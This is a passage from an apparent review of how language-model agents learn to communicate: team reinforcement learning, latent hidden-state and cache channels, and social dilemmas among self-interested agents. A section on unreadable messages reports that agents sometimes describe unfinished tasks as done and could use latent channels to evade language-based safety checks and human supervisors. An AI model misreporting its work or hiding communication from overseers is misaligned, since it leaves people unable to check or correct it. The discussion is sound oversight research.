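When q is 0.9, that chance is 0.73 in a team of four and 0.21 in a team of sixteen. To keep it at 0.73 with sixteen agents, each transfer would have to succeed 98 per cent of the time.

Any of the N agents may submit the list, which helps, but they tend to fail together because if one agent doesn't send its number, all the others lack it. Suppose each agent broadcasts its number with probability 0.9 and every broadcast arrives. The team can then succeed if at most one agent stays silent, since a single silent agent still receives all the other numbers. This happens 95 per cent of the time with four agents and 51 per cent with sixteen.

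In the second task, agents search a maze of 391 rooms for an exit. Each agent has an identical copy of the maze and starts in the same room. Every junction has three doors leading deeper into the maze, and the exit is at one of 27 dead ends. The shortest route to the exit takes 30 moves, but a systematic search can take 780, which is usually more than a single agent can make within its 8,192 tokens. Agents can use messages to avoid searching the same branch twice.

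Here any agent can succeed alone, so the best-of-N formula applies. If each agent succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one finds the exit rises from 0.76 with four agents to above 0.99 with sixteen. Communicating explorers therefore have to beat a baseline that improves with every added agent, and in a large enough team communication can add almost nothing to the success rate.

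### Results for pooling

The pooling teams used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 600 million parameters, and trained in groups of four for 200 updates. Their success rate on new problems rose from 1.6 to 93 per cent. Jha and colleagues also trained communicating teams in two other ways. Teams that learned by imitating everything successful teams had written reached 35 per cent, and teams whose agents were each rewarded only for submitting a correct list themselves reached 13 per cent.

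They then tested the same models in larger teams, without further training. The table gives the lead of the shared-reward teams in percentage points:

| Agents in the team | Lead over imitation | Lead over individual rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 58 | 81 |
| **6** | 80 | 85 |
| **8** | 53 | 55 |
| **12** | 18 | 18 |

With eight or more agents, the other two methods hardly ever succeeded, so the shared-reward teams' leads are close to their own success rates. With sixteen agents, all three methods did badly. An agent trained in a team of four has practised waiting for three messages, and its inbox can be in only eight states, depending on who has reported. With sixteen agents, the inbox can be in 32,768 states, and a full round of broadcasts takes 240 deliveries instead of 12. The shared-reward agents had learned a rule that carried over to teams two or three times as large, but it became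 less reliable as the teams grew.

### How one broadcast each became the norm

At the start of training, about half the teams had an agent that never sent its number. In most of the others, agents messaged each other one at a time. A few teams happened to broadcast, and those in which every agent broadcast exactly once had a success rate about 30 percentage points higher than teams that messaged one at a time, on the same problem and with the same version of the model. The shared reward therefore favoured broadcasting from early on.

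Halfway through, most agents were broadcasting, but many repeated themselves. By the end, about 80 per cent of teams had settled on one broadcast per agent, and the messages had shrunk to about 41 characters. The share of agents that read their inbox before sending their own number fell from 20 per cent at the start to 0.4 per cent at the end.

Part of this change had to do with timing. The untrained model typically wrote 700 to 880 words of reasoning before its first action, long enough for a teammate's message to interrupt it. Interrupted agents often dealt with their inbox and never sent their own number. After training, this initial reasoning was about 65 words, and every agent sent its number before a message could interrupt it.

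The agents took the broadcast from an example in the prompt, in which an agent announces that its number is forty-two and asks the others for theirs. Late in training, 23 per cent of messages still repeated part of that example word for word. When agents misreported their number, they said "forty-two" a quarter of the time. Training made the agents favour this way of communicating over others that the model also tried, and taught them to carry it out reliably. In 71 per cent of the remaining failures, communication had worked, but an agent that had received every number copied one wrongly into its answer.

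### Why agents with individual rewards fell silent

An agent's own number is useful only to its teammates, so with individual rewards, sending it uses tokens and earns the sender nothing. Late in training, agents that never sent a message were right 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent for agents that did, so training reinforced silence even though teams with a silent member succeeded less often. Nearly half the agents came to read their messages before sending anything, and many of them never sent any. Three-quarters of the failed teams had at least one silent member.

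This is a social dilemma, because all the agents would do better if everyone shared, but each does better by letting the others go first. The agents did not work this out, however. Silent agents mentioned rewards or credit in only 1 per cent of their reasoning, and in 47 per cent of their turns they planned to send their number but got caught up in their inboxes. The individual reward created no pressure in training to correct this. A shared reward does, because the silent agent loses along with everyone else.

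In the maze there is no such conflict. A teammate's report helps the agent that receives it find the exit, and agents with individual rewards did as well as agents with a shared reward.

### Results for searching

The explorers used a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, and did not start from scratch. They first learned from scripted demonstrations in which four explorers announced which branch they were taking and reported the ones they had finished. Agents that trained alone saw matching demonstrations without messages. These are the percentages of mazes that four agents solved:

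| Agents | After demonstrations only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages, shared reward** | 84.9 | 89.6 |
| **Messages, individual rewards** | 84.9 | 90.6 |
| **No messages, shared reward** | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| **Trained alone, best of four** | 81.8 | 80.2 |

The team did 19 points worse without messages, but that difference overstates the value of communication. Four agents that had trained alone did not communicate either, and they did ten points better than the team without messages. The team's agents had started from demonstrations by explorers who coordinated through messages. Without messages, they tended to take the first door on the list, and they did badly when the exit was behind the third. The agents trained alone spread out over the doors by chance.

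The fairer comparison is between the communicating team and the best of four agents trained alone, with the same number of training attempts and the same token allowance for each agent. The team led by 9.4 points, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the lead was 7.3 points and remained significant. With eight or more, the lead disappeared because the best of the agents trained alone found the exit almost every time.

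Much of the explorers' skill also came from the scripted demonstrations. After reinforcement learning, which added only about five points, they still used the two kinds of message they had seen in the demonstrations. Without demonstrations, teams solved 13.5 per cent of the mazes and separate agents solved 15.1 per cent. The maze results therefore show that agents that exchange messages can outperform separate agents on equal terms, but the pooling task is much better evidence that agents can learn from reward when to share.

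The explorers also made avoidable mistakes. Each of the four announced a branch before reading anyone else's announcement, so 40 per cent of these first claims duplicated a teammate's. Some agents declared a branch empty after seeing half of it or less, and 13 per cent of those branches contained the exit. Teams succeeded 61 per cent of the time when an agent had read a false report about the exit's branch, and 89 per cent of the time otherwise.

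Jha and colleagues tested only small models on only two tasks, and trained each version once. Each average comes from six tests of the same trained model, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. This uncertainty matters little for a gap of 58 points but could matter for a gap of seven.

### Hugging Face's cheaper version

Engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, adapted the pooling task within weeks. In their post of 26 November, kashif, mhassanch and colleagues (2026), in *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, describe an example that takes about five hours on two graphics processors and costs roughly $50. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), gives the results of a larger run on eight processors, again with four copies of Qwen3-0.6B:

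| | First five updates | Updates 71 to 75 |
|---|---|---|
| **Teams that succeeded** | 6.56% | 82.34% |
| **Tokens per team** | 12,827 | 8,026 |
| **Messages per team** | 3.48 | 6.28 |
| **Teams with one broadcast per agent** | 4.06% | 18.20% |

The trained team solved 26 of 32 new problems. The agents sent more messages but wrote fewer tokens overall, so the reduction must have come from their reasoning. They still repeated themselves, much like the teams of Jha and colleagues halfway through training. A smaller run with 50 updates reached 60.9 per cent.

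This replication confirms that the main result does not depend on one laboratory's software. But it repeats the task that requires communication, with the same model and team size, so it cannot show whether a team does better than separate agents. According to 智东西, later posts in the series will compare the two on equal budgets, using tasks that one agent can solve alone.

### Contracts and company accounts

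In the pooling task, agents didn't have to work out what to share, because each had a single number and the prompt told it to pass that number on. A lawyer with a 90-page contract, by contrast, first has to find the clause that matters. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built team problems from real contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem they identified a set of facts that were all needed, and together enough, to settle the answer. They then compared three conditions, using eight language models and a coordinator that chose who spoke next.

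Success fell by 22.9 percentage points on average when the facts were divided among the team instead of given to one model. It fell by another 19.9 points when the members had to find the facts themselves in the source documents. The first drop resembles the collaboration tax that Sun and colleagues measured with mazes and family trees. Better messaging alone would not eliminate the second drop.

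Some messages lowered the success rate. In one set of tax problems, a few members had documents but none of the decisive facts, and they sent messages anyway. Deleting those messages, with everything else unchanged, raised the success rate from 21.2 to 68.9 per cent. When members without decisive facts had no documents either, deleting their messages made no significant difference. On two sets of legal problems, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent, but raising it to 256 brought no further gain.

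Park, Jeong and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model with a reward that depended only on the quality of the final decision. In one experiment, each speaker chose the next speaker or ended the discussion. The model trained on financial questions, including some from a set based on long company documents. It trained on the questions from that set only in teams of two or three. Its average score on new questions from the set, answered in teams of four, rose from 25.5 to 40.8. The share of discussions in which every member spoke rose from 62.5 to 82.5 per cent, although the reward did not depend on who spoke. However, the researchers detected no increase in the share of decisive facts that members mentioned on these questions.

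A second experiment trained a coordinator and the other members together on commercial contracts. The coordinator learned to question every member in short sentences, and the score on contracts rose from 12.0 to 22.4. On merger agreements it still questioned every member, but the score rose only from 5.1 to 5.6. The agents' learned habit of taking part therefore carried over to new material more easily than their ability to say something useful.

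### Learning to organise without changing the model

Agents can also learn how to work together while their weights stay fixed. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) expressed a team's way of working as a written strategy. The strategy sets out the phases of a discussion, who takes part in each, what role each member has, and whether the others get a summary afterwards. One member reads the records of earlier discussions, proposes changes and tries them on training problems. The best strategies, up to ten, then stay fixed. On a new problem, the team runs each strategy once, and one member picks the most convincing answer.

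A team of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 learned its strategies from just 15 competition problems. Across five tests in mathematics and physics, these were the average scores:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **Best single member** | 48.8% |
| **Three copies of o3-mini, same strategies** | 56.0% |
| **o3-mini playing every role itself, similar budget** | 58.7% |
| **Perfect choice among the members' separate answers** | 59.0% |
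| **The mixed team** | 66.7% |

Pappu and colleagues rely most on the comparison with a perfect choice among the members' separate answers, because a team that beats it must have produced answers that no member had found alone. In one competition problem, all three members began with wrong answers. One had the right method but miscounted, another corrected the count, and the third checked it. But the perfect choice is among only three answers, while the team had up to ten discussions in which to find a good answer. The eight-point lead over o3-mini playing every role is more informative because the budgets were similar. The low score of the three identical copies suggests that this lead depended on combining different models, which the teams in *s3* did not do.

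A second team, tested on science, general knowledge and logic, scored 72.8 per cent, hardly better than the 72.1 per cent of one model playing all the roles. On 87.9 per cent of problems, at least one of the team's discussions had produced the right answer, but the team often failed to pick it. Across eight tests, teams improved more over their best member where outside judges could more easily tell correct from incorrect reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90). Success was easy to recognise in the maze, because an agent could detect at once that it had reached the exit.

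## Messages sent as internal states instead of words, 2024 to 2026

The language-model teams described so far exchanged text, but a language model works internally with long lists of numbers. Since about 2024, researchers have been passing these numbers directly between models as latent messages. DIAL and CommNet connected small networks this way in 2016, but their agents had to learn from scratch what the numbers meant, whereas a language model's internal numbers already encode a great deal before the model joins a team.

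### What a word leaves out

A language model turns each token it reads into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a few dozen layers, each of which outputs a new version of it, called a hidden state. The last hidden state determines how likely the model is to pick each possible next token. Suppose a robot's model gives "north" a probability of 55 per cent and "east" 45 per cent. If it picks "north", its teammate reads only that word, which doesn't show that "east" was nearly as likely.

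According to *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), one token can convey at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. This exaggerates the difference, because much of a hidden state may be useless to the receiver and a message usually has many tokens. A robot that slightly favors north over east could also write "north, or possibly east". CIPHER, one of the first latent systems, kept the alternatives by sending a weighted average of word vectors, in this case 0.55 times the vector for "north" plus 0.45 times the vector for "east".

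Text is also slow, because the sender has to run all its layers once for every token it writes, and the receiver then has to process the whole message again.

Some systems send hidden states, and others send the key-value cache. In every layer, a model computes a key and a value for each token. Later tokens use these through attention, the mechanism that TarMAC applied between agents. The model stores them in the cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. A copy of the model that receives this cache can continue as if it had read the same text.

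### Sending hidden states

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Interlat. A sender writes a plan, and the system saves the last-layer hidden state for each token. A small trained network called an adapter adjusts these vectors, which then take the place of the plan's words in the receiver's input.

The receiver and the adapter learn from examples of correct actions. One training term rewards the receiver for predicting differently when the message comes from another task. Without it, the receiver learned to ignore the messages. Another term keeps its predictions close to those it would make from the written plan. Receivers trained on hidden states alone learned very little, so training replaces a randomly varying proportion of the message, starting from the beginning, with the word vectors of the written plan.

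These are the percentages of household tasks that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model completed in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation:

| | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Interlat** | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| **Interlat with the plan in words** | 64.3 | 62.4 |
| **One agent trained on written plans** | 67.1 | 64.9 |
| **No message** | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| **Message from another task** | 61.4 | 61.9 |

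Interlat's lead over one agent trained on written plans almost disappears on new tasks. On a set of mathematics problems, that agent did better overall (38.4 per cent against 36.9), though Interlat did slightly better on the hardest ones.

Cutting the message to eight vectors reduced the time needed to produce it from 9.19 seconds to 0.39. Even when Du and colleagues trained the sender to write such short messages, the receiver completed 66.4 per cent of familiar tasks and 60.5 per cent of new ones. On the new tasks, it did no better with these messages than with no message.

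Interlat can connect different model families. A LLaMA model trained on messages from Qwen did as well as one trained on messages from its own family, but it had to learn to read that particular sender's messages.

StateBridge does without training. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StateBridge*, started from the problem that a model's input layer expects word vectors, while its last layer produces vectors of a very different kind. In one Qwen model they are about 140 times as long. StateBridge takes the hidden states behind the last 64 tokens of a message, centres and rescales them, and finds the rotation Q that brings them closest to the word vectors of the same tokens:

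minimise ‖SQ − R‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

S holds the hidden states and R holds the word vectors. The condition QᵀQ = I means that Q can rotate the whole set of vectors but can't change the distances and angles between them. When Peng and colleagues replaced the rotation with an unrestricted linear fit, average accuracy fell from 82.4 to 74.9 per cent. After the rotation, StateBridge shrinks each vector to the usual length of a word vector and moves it 30 per cent of the way towards the nearest word vector.

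The StateBridge tests used chains of four agents that planned, criticised, refined and answered questions in mathematics, science, medicine and programming. With four different models, chains using StateBridge scored 2.8 to 4.1 points higher on average than the same chains using text. StateBridge saves no writing time, because each sender still writes its message before StateBridge converts it. All the agents must also be copies of the same model.

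### Sending the cache

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects language models of different sizes and families. Both models read the same question, then a trained network combines their caches layer by layer and adds the result to the receiver's cache. A gate for each layer can block the sender's contribution. The two language models stay fixed.

With a very small Qwen model as the receiver and three senders, the method scored 3.1 to 5.4 points higher on average than text and was 1.5 to 14 times as fast. In one comparison, the sender took 1.3 seconds to write 80 tokens of advice, while merging the caches took 0.09 seconds.

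Most of Cache-to-Cache's gain did not require a second model's knowledge. Averaged over the four tests, it scored about 6.4 points more than the receiver did after ordinary fine-tuning. The receiver still gained 4.9 points when it merged its cache with that of an identical copy. Fu and colleagues leave open how to connect many models, since the training required grows with the number of models.

LatentMAS needs no training but works only between copies of one model. In this system, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced, agents don't write out their intermediate reasoning either. Each agent feeds its last hidden state h back into its own input as a new vector e, instead of choosing a token:

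e = h · W_a, where W_a ≈ W_out⁺ · W_in

W_in is the table that turns tokens into vectors, W_out converts the last hidden state into scores for tokens, and W_out⁺ approximately reverses that conversion. After a few dozen such steps, the agent passes its entire cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own. Only the last agent writes text.

Zou and colleagues report that a chain of four agents using LatentMAS was about four times as fast as the same chain using text, produced 71 per cent fewer output tokens and gained 2.8 per cent in accuracy. The accuracy figure is based on 24 pairs of scores, which differ by about 1.5 percentage points on average. LatentMAS's performance depends heavily on the model. In tests by Peng and colleagues, it averaged 55.1 per cent with OLMo3, a model from another family, compared with 73.9 per cent for text.

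LatentMAS still builds its message one step at a time. *Thought Blocks* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of the same name that produces the message in a single pass. After the sender finishes reading, a small trained network converts the sender's hidden states at the final position in every layer into, for example, four new vectors. The language model processes all four at once, drawing on a compressed version of its cache, and the resulting keys and values are the message. The small network learns by imitating the cache entries that a slower, step-by-step process would have produced.

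On average, Thought Blocks was 8.6 times as fast as text and 0.15 points less accurate. The speed-up ranged from about 2 to 19 times, depending on the model and type of task. Thought Blocks was 2.5 times as fast as LatentMAS and 0.72 points less accurate. It too works only between copies of the same model.

### How the channels learn

| System | Training of the channel | Works between different models | Accuracy compared with text, in points | Speed compared with text |
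|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interlat** | Correct examples | Yes, after training | +3.0 to +6.2 | Up to 24 times as fast, for shortened messages |
| **Cache-to-Cache** | Correct examples | Yes, after training | +3.1 to +5.4 | 1.5 to 14 times as fast |
| **Thought Blocks** | Imitation of a slower process | No | −0.15 | 8.6 times as fast |
| **StateBridge** | None | No | +2.8 to +4.1 | No gain |
| **LatentMAS** | None | No | About +1.5 | About 4 times as fast |

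The rows come from different tests and models, so they don't rank the systems. Most of the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer.

*s3* trained its text messages by reinforcement learning on the team's outcome, but none of the five trains its channel this way. One obstacle is that methods such as GRPO make successful tokens more probable, and a vector computed without any random choice has no probability to raise. A designer could add random noise to the vector or, as in DIAL, send errors back through the channel. Du and colleagues built three-agent teams in which errors can pass back through the channel, but those errors come from examples of correct actions, not from a team reward.

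### Does the receiver use the message?

A higher score with latent messages doesn't prove that the receiver used their content. The extra vectors might help the receiver regardless of what they contain. Researchers studying invented signals ran into the same problem in 2019.

The clearest test appeared in October 2026. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, used diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and revise all of it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. A science question with eight possible answers required two facts, and each of two agents received one of them, mixed with four irrelevant statements. The sender passed on four vectors of 128 numbers. The receiver's accuracy depended on what arrived:

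| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **None** | 72.6% |
| **The right one, exchanged four times** | 80.8% |
| **One from another question, exchanged four times** | 46.8% |
| **The right one, exchanged once at the end** | 87.8% |

Removing the message lowered the team's score by 8.2 points, from 80.8 to 72.6. This doesn't show why the message helped, because the receiver loses the content and the extra vectors at the same time. Swapping in a message from another question changes only the content, and the resulting difference of 34 points shows that the receiver relied on that content. The 34 points don't measure how much the original message helped, because Gazzaev and colleagues always took the substitute from a question with a different answer, so it could mislead the receiver.

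However, the experiment does not establish whether the vectors carried richer information than words could. Training encouraged each message to preserve the label of the correct answer, and choosing among eight labels takes only three bits. The vectors may have conveyed little more than a choice of answer, which a single word could also convey. Gazzaev and colleagues did not compare the channel with text.

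They also found that the best time to send depends on the task. In the science task, where each agent could interpret its own fact before sending it, one late exchange did better than four exchanges. In another task, one agent knew which table entry to look up, but only the other had the table. A request followed by a reply gave correct answers 100 per cent of the time, compared with 10.8 per cent for a single late exchange, because the second agent needed the request before it could find the answer.

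Swapping has given less favorable results for systems tested on ordinary questions. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested LatentMAS on medical exam questions that every agent could read. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with the cache from a different question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver apparently needed a normal-looking cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from. Across the seven combinations of Qwen models and tests, swapping changed the score by between −1.5 and +0.4 points.

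Cheng and colleagues then gave the sender facts that the receiver could not guess: four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word. The receiver had to choose the name that went with a given word. They also tested KVComm, which sends the cache from only some of the layers. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| System | Right cache | Cache from another example | Facts in the receiver's own prompt |
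|---|---|---|---|
| **LatentMAS** | 100.0 | 11.1 | 100.0 |
| **KVComm** | 31.6 | 22.6 | 99.8 |
| **Cache-to-Cache** | 23.0 | 22.7 | 99.8 |

LatentMAS can therefore transmit precise facts when the receiver needs them. Cache-to-Cache showed no sign of doing so, but its developers trained it with both models reading the same question, so it never had to carry facts that only one model had seen. Its gains on other tests, which may be real, don't show that it can replace a written message.

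Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found both effects. On competition mathematics, a small Qwen model scored 15 points higher with a LatentMAS message than without one. It kept 8.3 of those points when the message came from a different problem, so only 6.7 depended on the content. These figures are uncertain because the test used 60 problems. They also had the receiver generate its own latent message with the same amount of computation. On simpler mathematics, this worked at least as well as a message from another agent.

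### The dispute over unreadable messages

Another argument against words, besides speed, is their ambiguity. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that language evolved for people, who tolerate ambiguity, and that many different internal states lead to the same sentence. The receiver can't tell which of these states the sender was in, and its errors build up as the conversation continues.

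Agents usually need only the relevant facts from one another, not copies of each other's states, so this is usually not a serious problem. In the maze experiments by Sun and colleagues, pairs failed largely because they didn't ask for missing facts or check each other's answers. A richer channel would not by itself make agents do either.

The speed argument is stronger, but how much it matters depends on how much a team communicates. Guan and colleagues cite the number of messages OpenAI's agents exchanged while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. But those agents sent few messages relative to how much they wrote, so making messages faster to write would have saved little time unless the messages were extremely long. A chain in which every agent reads a long plan from the previous one could save much more.

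One objection to latent channels is that the systems above need either copies of one model or training for particular partners, whereas two companies' models can communicate in English without preparation. Hidden Messages also needs training for each task, and initial attempts to reuse its channel on other tasks brought no detectable benefit. Developers who can reach a commercial model only through its public interface can't use these methods, because they can't access its hidden states.

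The more serious objection is that people can't read the messages. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this makes failures harder to diagnose and that agents might use a latent channel to get around safety checks designed for language. Zhou and colleagues argue against the general preference for text by noting that agents sometimes describe a task as finished when they haven't done it. But a supervisor can check such a claim against the record of the agent's actions, and can't do the same with a vector because it contains no readable claim.

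Researchers have several ways to make latent messages more open to inspection, and all are limited:

- **Translation by another agent.** Peng and colleagues asked an agent to restate a medical plan from the StateBridge vectors alone. From 16 vectors, it recovered the diagnosis, the main symptoms and the alternatives that the plan had ruled out. It even used "koilonychia", a medical term for the patient's flat nails that did not appear in the last 16 tokens. This is one example, and those tokens did name the disease, so the agent may have supplied the symptom from general knowledge. With 128 vectors, it returned only a fragment of the plan.
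- **Translation by the sender.** LatentMAS has a debug mode that turns an agent's latent reasoning into text. Such text can help a developer find an error, but a fluent translation is not necessarily a complete one.
- **Pictures of the vectors.** Du and colleagues plotted Interlat's messages and found that those from the same kind of task formed clusters. The plots can reveal what a message is about but not what it tells the receiver to do.
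- **Changing one fact.** In the table task, Gazzaev and colleagues changed an entry in the sender's table, and the receiver gave the new entry as its answer every time. In a simpler task with a smaller model, it did so 72.9 per cent of the time. This is the strongest evidence about content, but it works only for facts that an investigator thinks of testing.

Researchers also disagree about privacy. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches could protect it, because the agents don't expose their text. Gazzaev and colleagues warn that vectors can contain sensitive information even if people can't read them.

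Liu and Guan and colleagues favour a compromise in which agents use text wherever people need to check the work and latent messages for frequent exchanges inside the system. Final answers and explanations would stay readable, but a supervisor could not see what the agents had told each other along the way, and a written explanation could leave out a latent message that changed the result.

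## Agents whose interests differ, 2017 to 2026

Most of the systems described so far had a single designer, who could give every agent the same reward. Agents that work for different owners have separate rewards. When agents from two competing delivery companies deal with each other, each company chooses what its own agent maximises. The mathematical model therefore replaces the common reward R(s, **a**) with a separate reward R_i(s, **a**) for each agent i. Rival companies are also unlikely to let each other see inside their agents, which rules out most centralised training. Agents may send misleading messages, because a sender can gain from the receiver's mistakes. Many of the agents in *s3* did not communicate when they had individual rewards, even though they had nothing to gain from lying.

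### Why separate learners stop cooperating

Suppose the agents of two delivery companies can each send the other a traffic report every morning. Preparing a report costs the sender 1 and is worth 2 to the receiver. An agent that neither sends nor receives one gets −2. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, with A's reward first:

| | B sends a report | B sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends a report** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
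| **A sends nothing** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it sends nothing, and the same is true for B. Sending nothing is called defecting. If A cooperates with probability x and B with probability y, A's average reward is

V_A = −2 − x + 2y

A's learning can change only x, and lowering x always raises V_A. Suppose both agents start at 0.5, where each earns −1.5, and each then lowers its probability of cooperating to 0.4. Each gains 0.1 from its own change but loses 0.2 from its partner's, so both now earn −1.6. They keep lowering their probabilities until both earn −2. Unlike the agents in the climbing game, which failed to find an outcome they both wanted, these agents would abandon mutual cooperation even if they started there. If both received the sum of the two rewards, −4 + x + y, both would learn to cooperate, but nobody can impose that sum on two companies.

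Repeating the game makes cooperation possible, because an agent can base its behaviour on what its partner did before. The best-known strategy of this kind, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. With a discount factor of 0.96, an agent that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and −2 in each later round, a discounted average of −1.92, while an agent that always cooperates gets −1 per round. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and learning agents tend to settle on it. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that pairs of ordinary policy-gradient agents trained on these payoffs averaged −1.98 per round.

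### Scarce apples and shared prey

In a payoff table, cooperating is a single move. In most real conflicts an agent has to learn how to cooperate, and defecting may also take skill. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied games of this kind. They call a game a sequential social dilemma if it has cooperative and defecting policies whose total rewards satisfy

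R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

Each agent gets a reward of R when both cooperate and P when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and its partner gets S. If T > R, an agent may defect out of greed, and if P > S, it may defect out of fear. The traffic reports meet both conditions, with R = −1, P = −2, S = −3 and T = 0.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which grow back. An agent can also fire a beam at the other, and two hits temporarily remove the target from the game. Hitting earns no reward, but it leaves the apples to the attacker, which is no advantage if they grow back faster than one agent can collect them. Each agent learned separately with its own deep Q-network for 40 million steps. The agents became aggressive when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and were more peaceful when apples were plentiful.

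In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both receive a larger reward if they are close together when one catches it. Both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of each skill, which a payoff table doesn't show. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

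Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such patience makes tit-for-tat worthwhile. But these agents acted only on what they currently saw, so they could not remember an attack and retaliate later.

### Allowing for a partner that learns

An ordinary learner treats its partner's policy as fixed during each update. LOLA, the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, takes into account that the partner is about to learn too. It adjusts the agent's policy to do well after the partner's next update. With one parameter θ for each agent, the rule is

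θ_1 ← θ_1 + δ · ∂V_1/∂θ_1 + δη · (∂V_1/∂θ_2) · (∂²V_2/∂θ_1∂θ_2)

Here δ is the agent's own step size, and η is the step size it assumes for its partner. The first term after θ_1 is the ordinary update. In the second term, ∂V_1/∂θ_2 measures how much the agent gains if its partner's policy changes, and the last factor measures how the agent's own policy changes the direction in which the partner learns.

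If the agents exchange traffic reports only once, the last factor is zero. B gains 1 by sending nothing whatever A does, so A has no influence on what B learns, and LOLA agents defect like any others. With repetition, A can respond to B's last move. Suppose A sends a report with probability p after B has sent one and with probability q after B has not. One more report from B then changes B's total reward by

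−1 + 2γ(p − q)

With γ at 0.96, p at 0.7 and q at 0.3, B loses 0.23 by sending the report, so it learns to stop sending it. If A raises p to 0.9, B gains 0.15 by sending the report and learns to send it. The ordinary update does not account for the benefit to A of B's sending, because that benefit appears only after B has learned.

In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent for ordinary learners. When LOLA agents had to estimate the update from sampled games, they averaged −1.17 and the probability was 66.4 per cent. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent scored −1.28 against an ordinary learner, which scored −1.54. Two ordinary learners scored −1.99 each, so an agent gains by switching to LOLA even if its partner does not.

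Foerster and colleagues also tested the method on a game in which an agent gains one point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two. Ordinary learners took every coin they could. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour. The stronger result therefore depends on reading the partner's network, which a competitor is unlikely to allow. Another objection, raised in *COLA* (2022), is that LOLA assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet.

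Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, removed the need for an agent to know its partner's internal workings. In their method, COALA-PG, an agent plays a long series of games against a partner that learns between games. The agent remembers the whole series and maximises its total reward across all the games, so it can learn by trial and error how its behaviour changes its partner.

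The partner learns from a batch of B games played in parallel, which complicates credit assignment. One action may slightly change the partner's next update and so affect all B games that follow. COALA-PG therefore uses the gradient

∇J = E[ Σ_b Σ_l ∇ log π(a_l^b | h_l^b) · (1/B) · ( G_l^b + Σ_b′ F_l^b′ ) ]

For the action a at step l of parallel game b, h is everything the agent remembers and G is the reward still to come in the current game. F is the reward from later games, summed over the whole batch. Suppose cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 now but changes the partner's behavior so that the agent's reward rises by 0.2 in each of ten later games. The term in brackets is −1 + 10 × 0.2 = 1, so training encourages cooperation. A method that counted only one of the ten later games would get −0.8 and discourage cooperation. In the experiments, a version that ignored the batch never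 got beyond mutual defection.

Whether agents cooperated depended on whom they trained with:

| Training partners | Result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary learners only** | The learning-aware agent extorts them, so that they cooperate more than it does |
| **Another learning-aware agent, after both have learned to extort** | Both learn to cooperate |
| **Learning-aware agents only, from the start** | Mutual defection |
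| **A mixture of both kinds** | Learning-aware agents cooperate with one another and extort the ordinary learners |

An agent that watches ordinary learners change discovers that it can influence others. When it meets an agent that resists extortion, it learns that extortion is not worthwhile. Meulemans and colleagues show that LOLA combines both experiences because it simulates a learner that starts from the partner's actual policy. When LOLA looks many steps ahead, the simulated learner drifts too far from the real partner, so both agents try to extort each other and earn little.

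The mixture also worked in a two-player game in which apples grow only if a player cleans a river. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. These results are limited to two-player games. A company whose agent learns in the ordinary way would also lose out to one whose agent is learning-aware.

### When talk is worth listening to

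Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and not binding. Suppose agent A promises to send B a traffic report tomorrow in return for one from B. A benefits from B's report whether or not it keeps the promise, so it would promise either way, and B learns nothing from the promise. When two cars approach a junction, "I am braking" is believable because both lose if they crash, but "I am in a hurry" is not, because either car would gain by going first. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that how much information such messages can convey depends on how far the players' interests overlap. Cicero's promises in Diplomacy were also cheap talk.

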